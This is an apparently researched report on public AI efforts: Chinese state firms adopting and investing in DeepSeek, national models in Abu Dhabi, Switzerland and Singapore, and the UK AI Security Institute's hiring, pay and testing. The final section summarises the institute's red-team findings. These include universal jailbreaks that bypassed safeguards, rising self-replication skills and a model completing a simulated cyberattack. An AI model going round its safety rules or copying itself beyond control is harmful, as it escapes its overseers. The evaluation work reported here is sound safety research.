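DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. According to *SOEs actively deploying DeepSeek AI models* (Li, 2025), by 26 February Sinopec, PetroChina, China National Offshore Oil, Sinochem, CHN Energy and China Southern Power Grid had installed DeepSeek's models on private systems and connected them to their own models. Sinopec wanted help with seismic data, chemical research and customer service. The three state telephone companies had already added DeepSeek to their cloud services, and RCR Wireless describes China Telecom as the first telephone company in the world to adopt it.

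Trivium China's *Chinese state institutions rapidly adopt DeepSeek* (2025) explains why adoption was so fast. Before DeepSeek, the best models had been either foreign or closed, which made them risky or expensive for Chinese state bodies. A company could download DeepSeek's weights, run them on its own computers and keep its data in-house.

For the energy companies, adopting DeepSeek's R1 was partly a judgment on their own models. They already had language models but still installed R1 within weeks, which suggests that their engineers thought it was better at something important. Fashion may also have played a part. R1 was front-page news, and state-owned companies had a political reason to be seen using a famous Chinese model.

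The evidence is weaker for the telephone companies, because they sell cloud computing and have to offer the models that customers ask for. Offering DeepSeek did not mean that China Telecom had given up on TeleChat. Its later test results are stronger evidence. In July 2025, about five months after it began offering DeepSeek's models, its own T1 still scored below DeepSeek's R1 on all four tests in the company's comparison.

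China Telecom keeps training models partly to secure its supply of them. American sanctions have cut the company off from advanced chips, and it cannot count on DeepSeek to keep publishing its best work. Nobody can take back weights that are already public, but DeepSeek could withhold future models, and a company that has never trained one would find it hard to start quickly.

Central state companies are also under pressure from their owner, SASAC, which told them in February 2025 to give AI priority in their plans for 2026 to 2030 and to spend more on research. An executive who only installed DeepSeek would have little to show in response, so some companies will build models that nobody needs. Li Jin, chief researcher at the China Enterprise Research Institute, told China Daily that central state companies should concentrate on the talent they already have and not on "competing for talent".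 This advice is realistic given the limits on what these companies can pay, but it makes a frontier laboratory inside one of them even less likely.

Training a model also teaches a company how to use one. Trivium China expects the benefits of DeepSeek to go to state-owned companies with strong digital teams. Many have no such team. In a 2022 survey of executives at state-owned companies, only 4.5 per cent said that digital projects inside their companies were meeting expectations. But a company can gain much of this experience by adapting an open-weight model, at a fraction of the cost. One or two large telephone companies with their own data centres have a reasonable case for training from scratch, but it is hard to see why an oil company should do so.

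### The state's stake in DeepSeek

In 2026 the state companies, which already used DeepSeek's models, became part owners of the company. Until then DeepSeek had relied on money from the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng.

DeepSeek raised about 51 billion yuan in its first outside funding round, which closed in June. 陈 (2026), in *DeepSeek完成500亿元创纪录融资，交易架构设计特殊*, reports that Liang supplied 20 billion of this and that the other investors had to put their money into a partnership he managed. They received no votes and could not sell for five years. The only exception was the National AI Industry Investment Fund, a state fund, which invested about 1 billion yuan directly, received votes and could sell at any time. Its stake was only 0.28 per cent of the company, according to 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026).

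DeepSeek's second funding round, in October, raised 105.5 billion yuan. According to 智东西's summary of The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, state investors supplied about 27 per cent of it, compared with 2 per cent of the first round. The 27 per cent is the state's share of the new money, not its stake in DeepSeek.

Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* cites company records showing that the partnership for second-round investors owns 17.3 per cent of DeepSeek. 杨 (2026) lists each investor's share of the partnership in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*. Multiplying that share by 17.3 per cent gives the investor's indirect holding in DeepSeek.

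| Investor | Type | Share of the partnership | Implied share of DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | private | 9.57% | 1.65% |
| CATL, a battery maker (three funds) | private | 9.57% | 1.65% |
| China Mobile | state | 7.65% | 1.32% |
| CITIC Securities | state | 7.65% | 1.32% |
| Fund linked to China Life | state | 4.78% | 0.83% |
| China Telecom | state | 2.87% | 0.50% |

For all state investors in the second round, the calculation is

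27% × 17.3% ≈ 4.7 per cent.

Adding the national fund's earlier stake brings the total to about 5 per cent, close to the 4.9 per cent of Zhipu that government bodies own. The true total could be somewhat higher, because state banks and other public bodies also hold small amounts through investment funds.

DeepSeek is partly state-owned, but the state does not control it through its shares. According to 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, the second-round investors have no votes either, and Liang's company still manages their partnership. The national fund has votes, but far too few to decide anything. The Chinese government can influence DeepSeek in other ways, such as through the rules on registering models, but it could already do so before it owned any shares.

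DeepSeek needed the money largely for chips. During the four months of fundraising, the Chinese price of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan, more than five times the price in most other countries. At the higher price, the whole second round would buy about 5,500 servers, or 44,000 chips. A partnership makes sense for both sides because state companies have the capital and data centres that DeepSeek lacks, and DeepSeek has researchers that those companies would struggle to hire. 杨 reports that most industrial investors were interested in working with DeepSeek on technology and products, and that many investors wanted to support Chinese models.

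The state bought into DeepSeek after the company had succeeded, so it did not have to guess which laboratory would do well, as Beijing had done unsuccessfully with BIGAI. But waiting meant paying a higher price. AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars, reports that a July filing implied a valuation of 350.88 billion yuan in the first round. Yicai Global gives 615.5 billion after the second. Allowing for the new money, investors in October paid about 45 per cent more for the same share of the company than investors in June. China Telecom paid about 3 billion yuan, or $450 million, for half a per cent.

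These investments do not show whether a state can run a frontier laboratory. DeepSeek built V3 and R1 before it had any outside shareholders, and 陈 notes that many people in the Chinese industry credit its breakthroughs to this, because nobody was pressing it to make money. A small, mostly non-voting stake would also not satisfy Schneier and Sanders. One potential state investor stayed out of the second round because its rules did not allow the required structure. 杨 reports that others asked for better terms through the funds they invested in and were almost always told that the terms were not negotiable.

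## National language models in the Emirates, Switzerland and Singapore

Abu Dhabi, Switzerland and Singapore have each paid for a family of language models, and none faces chip controls as strict as China's. Their projects therefore give some idea of how public laboratories perform when they can get Nvidia's best chips. Abu Dhabi's researchers focused on large models, the Swiss on data that anyone can inspect, and the Singaporeans on the languages of South-East Asia.

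### Falcon-180B

The Technology Innovation Institute is the applied-research arm of an Abu Dhabi government council. Its engineers began writing their training software in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out, and released Falcon-180B in September 2023. The model has 180 billion parameters and uses all of them on every token. According to Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues (2023), in *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models*, it learned from 3.5 trillion tokens:

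C ≈ 6 × (180 × 10⁹) × (3.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That was three times the computation used to train PengCheng.Mind and more than four times that used for Meta's Llama 2 70B, both from the same year. It was also slightly more than DeepSeek used for V3 fifteen months later. The institute trained the model on 4,096 Nvidia A100 chips in Amazon's cloud. The connections between the chips were slow, so the engineers wrote their own software to split up the work.

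In experiments with small models, the Falcon team found that web pages alone, if strictly filtered and stripped of duplicates, could work better than data that included hand-picked sources such as books and scientific papers. Many developers had believed that a good model needed such sources. The team's web dataset, RefinedWeb, may have had more lasting influence than the model. Guilherme Penedo led the work on RefinedWeb and later on the FineWeb datasets at the American company Hugging Face. The Swiss team trained Apertus largely on the FineWeb datasets.

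Almazrouei and colleagues called Falcon-180B the best open model and one of the three best language models in the world, alongside GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 Large. The first claim was plausible, since no rival had published a training run of that size. The evidence for the world ranking was weaker because it came from the institute's own tests, mostly of common sense and question answering, and only a few tasks were used to compare the model with GPT-4.

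### Why Falcon lost its position

The lead lasted less than a year. In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model it had trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. By the same formula, training it took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times as much as Falcon-180B.

The institute did not try to match this. The *Falcon2-11B Technical Report* (2024), published in the same month, describes a model with 11 billion parameters. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists two later flagships, Falcon 3 with 10 billion parameters and Falcon-H1 with 34 billion. The institute trained Falcon-H1 on about 18 trillion tokens, using 4,096 of Nvidia's newer H100 chips and roughly 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP of computation. Abu Dhabi had therefore not withdrawn its support. In 2025 the institute still used about as much computation for its largest model as in 2023, but that was no longer enough for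 a leading position.

Falcon-180B was also awkward to use because it typically needed eight 80-gigabyte A100 GPUs, while Llama 2 70B fits on two. It was trained on about 19 tokens per parameter, close to Chinchilla's ratio, but Almazrouei and colleagues knew that a smaller model trained for longer would have been cheaper to run. They also concentrated on pretraining, in which a model learns from raw text, and left for later most of the work on following instructions, which chatbot users notice at once.

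The institute's newest models have narrower purposes. In October 2026 it released Falcon-Emirati, which Alsuwaidi (2026, *Falcon-Emirati*) presents as having learned the local dialect and culture. The model has 7 billion parameters, according to the newspaper Al-Ittihad (2026). A day later the institute released a speech-recognition model (Muneer, Saraf and Gundluru 2026, *Introducing Falcon ASR*). Building a model for Emirati Arabic is a sensible job for a public institute because private firms have little reason to do it, but it is far more modest than ranking third in the world.

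Abu Dhabi still pays for large models outside the institute that built Falcon. MBZUAI developed the K2 Horizon models, which come in six versions. Combs (2026), in *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models*, reports that one of them can run on a watch. "Fully open" means that the developer publishes the training data and code as well as the parameters.

### Apertus and its data rule

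Lu and colleagues, who include leaders of the Swiss and Singaporean projects, say that the launch of Alps, a public supercomputer with about 11,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, prompted Switzerland's decision to build a language model. Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, worked with the national supercomputing centre to train the model, Apertus, on up to 4,096 of those chips. The American government had the Frontier supercomputer in 2022 but started no comparable project.

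*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The team trained both on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40 per cent of the data not in English. It puts the larger model's training compute at 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Running so many chips together took a lot of repair work. A fault in Nvidia's driver interrupted some processors at random, and a bug in the Linux operating system crashed whole machines. The engineers also tried a less precise number format, which made training 26 per cent faster. But after about 300 billion tokens the model's error jumped, so they went back to an earlier copy of the model and the old format. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) calls the help of Nvidia and HPE, the computer's maker, "instrumental".

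The Swiss team wanted to use only openly available data whose owners had not objected. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated crawlers which pages to avoid. Most developers who respect these files check them only when they collect a page. The Swiss team applied the January 2025 versions to all web text collected since 2013. If a newspaper blocked AI crawlers in 2024, the team also removed its articles from 2015. This filtering removed about 8 per cent of the English tokens and 4 per cent of those in other languages. The team kept sites that had no such file, so its rule did not require owners' consent.

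The team also wanted to stop the model from reciting its training text. During training it used a "goldfish" loss, which ignores some of the tokens:

loss = −(1 ÷ |G|) × Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | earlier tokens)

Gᵢ is 0 for the roughly 2 per cent of tokens that the software skips and 1 for the rest, and |G| is the number of tokens it doesn't skip. The preceding 50 tokens determine whether a token is skipped, so identical copies of a passage have the same gaps. The model never learns to predict the skipped tokens and tends to make mistakes there when it reproduces the passage. In tests with 10,672 passages from old books, it reproduced only 22 nearly word for word. These came from works such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible, whose many online copies have different line breaks and therefore different gaps.

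### What explains Apertus's lower scores

Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested Apertus against private open-weight models of similar size and against the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 32B, which, like Apertus, is fully open.

| Test | Apertus 70B | Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | OLMo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 69.6 | 87.5 | 86.6 | 77.9 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 30.8 | 60.3 | 67.8 | 44.3 |
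| MBPP (programming) | 47.0 | 75.6 | 74.6 | 41.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 75.2 | 90.8 | 86.3 | 86.0 |
| INCLUDE (regional knowledge, 44 languages) | 58.2 | 71.9 | 70.0 | 52.9 |
| SwitzerlandQA (Swiss knowledge) | 67.2 | 74.3 | 70.0 | 62.2 |
| HellaSwag (common sense, many languages) | 55.3 | 53.8 | 51.5 | 53.0 |

Apertus scored lower than both private models, even on the team's own test of knowledge about Switzerland. But it beat Llama at translating to and from Romansh, the least spoken of the four national languages, for which the team had prepared about 46,000 training examples.

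Computing power explains very little of the gap with Llama. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, which took roughly 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than Apertus. Lu and colleagues give 6.4 million chip-hours for that model, compared with about 6 million for Apertus. These figures exclude trial runs, though, and Meta had the resources for far more of them.

The rule on web data probably explains only a modest part of the gap. It applied to both sizes of Apertus, and the smaller one did well. Before any training in following instructions, Apertus 8B scored 61.6 on MMLU and Llama 3.1 8B scored 63.4. Averaged over seven tests of factual knowledge, Apertus led by 56.9 to 53.2. At 70 billion parameters, Apertus trailed Llama by 65.2 to 75.9 on MMLU and by 58.9 to 66.7 on the average. If missing web pages were the main problem, the smaller model should also have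 fallen noticeably behind. This isn't conclusive, because a larger model can store more rare facts and so may lose more when good sources are missing. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.9 on MMLU, so a better choice of data could clearly have helped.

Something probably went wrong in the larger training run itself. The learning rate sets how much the parameters change at each step. Developers usually lower it near the end of training, which quickly improves the model. This worked for Apertus 8B, but the 70B model hardly improved. The team's main explanation is that the learning rate was too low from the start and that a tight schedule left no time to find a better one. A team that had trained several models of this size would have been less likely to make this mistake.

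The team also excluded datasets with restrictive licences when it taught the models to answer questions. In a test on a half-finished 8B model, this lowered the score on MMLU with step-by-step answers from 53.8 to 39.1, and on a more strictly marked version from 51.3 to 25.3. The average of the other eleven tests did not change. The steeper drop under strict marking suggests that the model answered in the expected format less often. The finished 8B model, also trained without those datasets, scored 60.9 on MMLU, so the team made up most of the loss.

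Apertus did not go through reinforcement learning, the last stage of training for most of the rival models, and this matters more in mathematics and programming. It probably accounts for much of the 30-point gap with Llama on MATH, but nobody has published a version of Apertus that would show how much. On MMLU, the 70B model was 11 points behind Llama after pretraining and 18 points behind after the later stages, so well over half of the final gap came from pretraining. The split is rough because the two scores come from slightly different forms of the test.

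### SEA-LION's change of method

AI Singapore, a government-funded programme at the National University of Singapore, decided to build a language model in late 2022. Lu and colleagues say its main aim was to have people who knew how to train one. Meta's first Llama was available, but its licence did not allow commercial use, so the team trained two small models from scratch, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. It released them in late 2023 as SEA-LION, short for Southeast Asian Languages in One Network.

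By the next version, private firms were publishing much stronger models under looser licences. They were also training on so much text that a government team limited to legally usable data could not keep up. But the firms' models were still poor at languages such as Khmer, Burmese and Lao. AI Singapore therefore stopped training from scratch and began further training other developers' models. It has since used models from Meta, Google, Alibaba and Nvidia. *OpenSeal* (2026), a report on another South-East Asian model, notes that the fourth version had one branch built on Google's Gemma 3 and another on Alibaba's Qwen 3.

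Ng, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-LION*, report that they built the third version by training Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on another 200 billion tokens, little more than 1 per cent of what Meta had used for Llama. About 55 per cent of the tokens were in South-East Asian languages, 25 per cent were in English and 20 per cent were computer code. They included English and code because a model trained only on new material loses old skills. The extra training took six days for Llama and ten for Gemma on eight rented servers.

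The team then taught the models to follow instructions, partly with a dataset from BAAI and 5 million examples that larger Google and Alibaba models had generated. On SEA-HELM, AI Singapore's own set of tests, the adapted Llama scored 61.8, up from 41.5 for Meta's original, and the adapted Gemma scored 69.4, up from 55.3 for Google's. The choice of base model mattered about as much as the adaptation, since the original Gemma already scored about 14 points higher than the original Llama.

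*SEA-LION-v4.8*, AI Singapore's September 2026 report, describes models based on Nvidia's Nemotron 3. The larger one has 120 billion parameters and uses 12 billion for each token. After extra pretraining, this model writes an answer, and a much larger Nvidia model calculates which tokens it would have given high probability at each point. Training then moves the AI Singapore model's probabilities towards those of the Nvidia model. This corrects the AI Singapore model's own mistakes, which a fixed set of example answers may not cover.

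| Language | Nvidia's original, 120B | SEA-LION v4.8, 120B |
|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 5.0 | 31.4 |
| Tamil | 21.8 | 56.4 |
| Vietnamese | 55.3 | 70.4 |
| Thai | 56.6 | 68.7 |
| Malay | 68.7 | 73.3 |
| Filipino | 66.9 | 71.0 |
| Indonesian | 70.8 | 73.1 |
| Average | 49.3 | 63.4 |

Burmese and Tamil account for about three-fifths of the total gain. Adaptation added only two points in Indonesian, which has far more text online. The comparison covers only Nvidia's models, so it does not show whether SEA-LION is better than the latest unmodified models from Google or Alibaba.

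Singapore also inherited a weakness in Nvidia's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. The tokenizer works from a fixed list of word pieces that has few for some Asian scripts, so it cuts Khmer, Lao and Tamil into about five times as many tokens as an earlier SEA-LION tokenizer did. A Tamil document therefore takes up about five times as much of the model's working space and costs more to process. AI Singapore has postponed changing the list, which would require retraining the parts of the model that read and write tokens.

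### Training a national model or adapting a private one

None of the three teams has published what its models cost. The costs in the table are estimates based on a price of $2 per chip-hour, which DeepSeek used in its published figure for V3. For Falcon, we also assumed that the chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed. All the estimates cover only the final training. Lu and colleagues cite an estimate from Epoch AI that all the computing for a model comes to 1.2 to 4 times as much as the final training.

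| | Falcon-180B | Apertus 70B | SEA-LION v4.8, 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money (estimated) | $17 million | $12 million | $17,000, on top of Nvidia's free base model |
| Chips | 4,096 A100s in Amazon's cloud | up to 4,096 GH200s on a public supercomputer | 32 H200s, then about 112 for one day |
| Aim | a leading open model | lawful data and full openness | South-East Asian languages |
| Result | among the best open models for less than a year | largest fully open model at release, well behind private ones in ability | 14 points above its base model in the region's languages |
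| Users | no published count | canton of Ticino, medical researchers at EPFL | no published count |

Training SEA-LION took about 8,700 chip-hours, roughly one seven-hundredth of Apertus's total. For a government that mainly wants a model that works in its own languages, adapting an existing model is a much better use of money than building a new one. The Swiss would probably have got a stronger assistant by adding Romansh to Llama, which was already better than Apertus at answering questions about Switzerland.

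They could not have met their own aim by building on Llama, because Meta does not publish its training data. Lu and colleagues offer another argument for training from scratch, which they call "capability debt". They argue that skill at training models comes with practice, and that a country that postpones training will find it harder to start later. The trouble Apertus had with its learning rate supports this. But a country can get some practice cheaply, as Singapore did with its two small models. Abu Dhabi's early experience with a very large model also did not keep Falcon among the leading models.

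Like Shanghai AI Laboratory, Singapore depends on private firms continuing to publish strong models, but it has reduced that risk by changing suppliers. It also owns SEA-HELM and the training data it has collected in the region's languages, and can reuse both with the next base model. Falcon-180B's parameters could not be reused in this way once better models were free to download.

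## Hiring and output at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute has hired more than 100 technical staff, with permission to depart from the usual civil-service rules on recruitment and pay. Its record is good evidence on whether a ministry can hire people who understand frontier models, but not on whether a government could build one, because the institute only tests them.

### From taskforce to institute

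The British government announced a taskforce on large AI models in April 2023, with £100 million of initial funding, and soon put the technology investor Ian Hogarth in charge. Yarin Gal, an Oxford academic, was its first research director (Christ Church, Oxford, *Professor Yarin Gal appointed Research Director of UK AI taskforce*). In November 2023, at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. It became the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

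The AI Security Institute says it has a budget of £66 million a year and "long-term resourcing commitments". That is a lot of money for a testing body but would be very little for a developer, since we estimated that the final training run of Switzerland's Apertus alone cost about $12 million. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has the backing of the prime minister's office, and describes itself as a start-up inside the government.

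The institute also has priority access to public computers in a national programme worth more than £1.5 billion, which it shares with other researchers. One of the programme's machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has about 5,400 Nvidia GH200 chips. The Swiss trained Apertus on fewer chips of the same type, so Britain has the hardware for a national language model of that size, but it gave the institute a different job.

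Public supercomputers are of limited use for testing closed models, because OpenAI and Anthropic keep their models' parameters on servers they control and outside testers usually query the models remotely. The institute can use its own chips more freely for experiments on open-weight models.

### Exceptions to open competition

British law normally requires departments to fill civil-service jobs on merit through fair and open competition. This guards against ministers hiring their friends, but it is slow. In 2024 the institute raised the problem with the regulator, the Civil Service Commission. According to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the researchers the institute wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying. The Commission gives no evidence for that figure, and a week sounds fast even for industry,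 but AI companies can certainly hire faster than a government department.

The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act lets the Commission exempt an appointment from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it or if the appointment is part of a government employment scheme. The department relied on the first ground, arguing that the institute had to start work quickly and that nobody elsewhere in government had the necessary skills.

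The Commission then tried a new method, which it calls class approvals. It approved a type of role and a way of filling it, and the institute could hire a small number of people within those limits. Candidates had to go through several technical and behavioural interviews. The institute regularly reported its hires, and the Commission checked that the institute had kept to the conditions.

After the institute showed it could follow these rules, the Commission expanded the pilot and let the department use more exceptions. The Commission publishes the exceptions it approves for senior posts, from Pay Band 2 upwards. It has since extended the method to other public bodies, so other departments may now be able to hire specialists this way.

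Exceptions are a poor basis for a permanent staff because, according to the Commission, they give a department specialist skills "for a fixed period". A less open process also makes it easier to hire from a small circle of people who already know one another. AI safety is a small field, and several of the institute's leaders came from the same few companies. The interviews and reports reduce this risk but cannot remove it.

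The institute still advertises many of its jobs. For the red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, an advertisement with a deadline in September 2026, sets out up to six stages:

1. an initial assessment of the application
2. a screening call
3. a research interview
4. a technical assessment
5. a behavioural interview
6. a final interview with senior leaders.

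Successful candidates then need a criminal-record check and basic security clearance before they can start. All this is unlikely to fit into a week. The institute has not published how long hiring usually takes, so the exceptions may have made it as fast as its competitors or only faster than other parts of government.

The AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, while non-technical staff have to meet the ordinary civil-service nationality rules. Security vetting is stricter. For one engineering post, the institute's *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* required a level of clearance that normally takes five years of residence in Britain. A researcher new to the country could therefore join the institute but might not qualify for some of its most sensitive work.

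### Base salary and technical allowance

The institute adds a "technical talent allowance" to a civil-service base salary:

pay = base salary + technical allowance

Staff receive both the base salary and the allowance in their monthly pay. The government also pays 28.97 per cent of the base salary, but not of the allowance, into the employee's pension. The table gives the pay scale from the July and September 2026 advertisements, with pension contributions calculated from it.

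| Level | Total pay | Base salary | Technical allowance | Employer's pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | about £11,500 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | about £13,700 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | about £17,900 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | about £21,600 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 | about £21,600 |

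The allowance makes up between 39 and 50 per cent of the total. Levels 6 and 7 have the same base salary, so the whole difference in pay between them comes from the allowance. These jobs are outside the government's standard pay framework for digital and data specialists.

Most researchers earn less than the maximum. In a June 2026 advertisement, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, the AI Security Institute said it expected to hire at Level 4, or at Level 5 for an exceptional candidate. The institute's *Sub Team Lead* lists a salary of between £105,000 and £145,000 for the leader of a small research team.

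The June advertisement lists the same total pay as the later ones, but its base salaries are £2,700 to £3,580 lower and its allowances higher by the same amount. The base probably went up with the annual civil-service pay rise, and the institute cut the allowance to match. A new recruit in July therefore got the same pay as one in June, plus about £800 to £1,000 more in pension contributions. The institute evidently sets total pay for each level and uses the allowance to make up the difference between that total and the civil-service salary.

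The top salary on the scale, £145,000, is roughly $190,000. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic commonly advertised research jobs in San Francisco with base salaries from about $300,000, plus shares that can be worth more than the salary. Jobs in London may pay less, and the institute's pension is generous, but a senior researcher probably gives up at least half of what a frontier developer would pay. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) agrees that the institute pays less than the private sector but says it has attracted excellent people anyway.

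Its budget would allow higher salaries. If it had 100 technical staff and paid every one of them the maximum, the bill with pensions would be

100 × (£145,000 + £21,600) ≈ £16.7 million,

or a quarter of £66 million. The real number of staff is higher than 100, and the institute has to pay for policy staff, grants and computing too. Still, it could afford to pay a few dozen leading researchers much more. The limit seems to come from what the British government is willing to pay a civil servant, and a country that wanted to build models would meet the same limit with a larger number of people.

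Schneier and Sanders's plan would move the staff of OpenAI and Anthropic to civil-service pay. The institute recruited people from those companies only after it had nearly doubled the civil-service salary, and it needed about a hundred of them, whereas the plan would need thousands.

### Growth and departures

The AI Security Institute had about 30 technical staff in May 2024 and counted more than 100 by mid-2026, including former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Tripling in about two years is fast for a government body. "More than 100" is too vague to show whether the institute was still growing in the second half of 2026.

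One reason experienced people accept the lower pay is that they believe in the work. Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety teams at both OpenAI and DeepMind, explains in *Why I joined AISI* that he joined because he thought coordination between AI developers and governments was important and too few people were working on it. A government that wanted to build a commercial chatbot could not rely on the same motive to attract staff.

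Many of the early leaders have left or moved to smaller roles. Nitarshan Rajkumar, one of the institute's founders, left the civil service in August 2024 after two years (UKTN, *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service*, 2024). In autumn 2025 Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced Oliver Ilott as director (Transformer, *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*). Beaumont had also left the post by the end of November 2026, when Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, as joint directors, sent the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

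Jade Leung stepped back as chief technology officer at the end of September 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) cites personal circumstances. She also gave up her job as the prime minister's AI adviser and became the institute's vice-chair, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford University.

Irving was still chief scientist in June 2026, but by November the institute's careers page listed him as a former chief scientist. In his essay *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he says he is moving back to the San Francisco area for family reasons and will continue to advise the institute, and he calls the job his favourite so far. People rarely criticise an employer in a farewell, especially one they will keep advising, but he has little obvious motive to invent the family reasons.

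The departure of Yarin Gal, the first research director, is less well documented. Christ Church, Oxford described him in 2025 as both a tutor at the college and a research director at the institute, so he had an academic job throughout. A job advertisement from spring 2026 still named him as an adviser to the red team. By June, the institute's list of leaders showed Chris Summerfield as research director, and in November its careers page described Gal as a former research director. The institute had in effect borrowed a professor, much as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence did, and professors in such arrangements usually return to their universities.

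Irving took colleagues with him. His new non-profit, Resolution, works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Its founders include Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from the institute's alignment team, and more of that team's researchers were to follow. It plans to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

Coefficient Giving soon awarded Resolution $160 million (about £120 million), nearly two years of the institute's budget. Of that, $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. Resolution reports in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that the process took six weeks from the first conversation to the confirmed grant. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving calls the grant its largest ever for AI safety.

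Resolution says it pays much more than non-profits and universities usually do, though it will not match the shares that frontier developers offer. The institute therefore has to compete with rich charities as well as companies for safety researchers. These charities can offer the same sense of purpose with better pay and no civil-service rules, so a government's main remaining attractions are its influence over policy and access to officials.

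Without published turnover figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the institute loses staff faster than an AI company does. The people whose destinations are known went to a non-profit and to universities. None of the leaders named here is known to have left for a frontier developer, which is weak evidence against the fear that companies will outbid governments for their best researchers. But this is a small group, and junior staff may have made different choices.

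Some turnover is useful to a testing body because its researchers' knowledge of industry methods goes out of date. A researcher who left DeepMind in 2023, for example, knows how it trained models that year. The institute can replace that knowledge only by hiring people who left industry more recently or by working closely with the companies. Irving writes that some research is easiest inside an AI company, such as work that needs very large reinforcement-learning runs or full access to a frontier model's internal calculations.

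He also thinks friction with the rest of government has fallen, because good results earn an organisation more freedom. The Civil Service Commission calls this "earned autonomy". Both have a stake in this account, but the growing number of exceptions supports it.

### Models tested and what the tests found

By December 2025 the institute had evaluated more than 30 advanced models, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). That is an average of more than one a month since November 2023. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), the British government says the institute's testing team is the largest of any government-backed AI body.

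The Frontier AI Trends Report combined two years of these results. Its main measurements concern dangerous abilities and the defences against misuse:

- In cybersecurity, the best models completed about half of the tasks set at apprentice level, up from about a tenth in early 2024. The length of the cyber tasks that models could complete on their own was doubling roughly every eight months.
- In tests of skills that a model would need to copy itself to other computers, the success rate rose from about 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent in 2025.
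- The testers looked for a "universal jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safety rules on a whole range of forbidden topics. On one model they needed about ten minutes. On another, released six months later, they needed more than seven hours.

The longer search time shows that some developers had greatly improved their defences. But UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) notes that the testers eventually got past the defences of every system they tried, and that protection varied between companies. These were controlled tests by specialists, so they do not show how often criminals succeed.

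In spring 2026 the AI Security Institute tested the cyber abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and reported that it was the second model to finish one of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from beginning to end. In such a test, a model must carry out many steps in the right order, such as getting into a network, finding passwords and moving on to other machines, with no person correcting it. This is much closer to a real attack than answering questions about hacking, although a simulated network may lack the defences and alarms of a real one.

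Tests like these are becoming expensive. In July 2026 the institute warned that cheap tests can make a model look less dangerous than it is, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Repeated attempts are one reason. If a model has a 5 per cent chance of completing an attack each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

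1 − 0.95ⁿ.

The chance of success is 5 per cent with one attempt and 92 per cent with 50. An attacker with enough money can make the 50 attempts, so a tester who can afford only one will badly underestimate the danger. Giving the model more time to think and correct itself in each attempt has a similar effect. The institute's fixed budget will therefore buy fewer good tests as models improve, unless computing gets cheaper at the same rate.

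The institute has also measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cybersecurity. It found that DeepSeek V4-Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. On a general index, yaroslavvb put GLM-5.2 3.4 months behind, which is fairly close to the institute's estimate given that the two cover different abilities. Such measurements help governments estimate how long they have to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes freely available.

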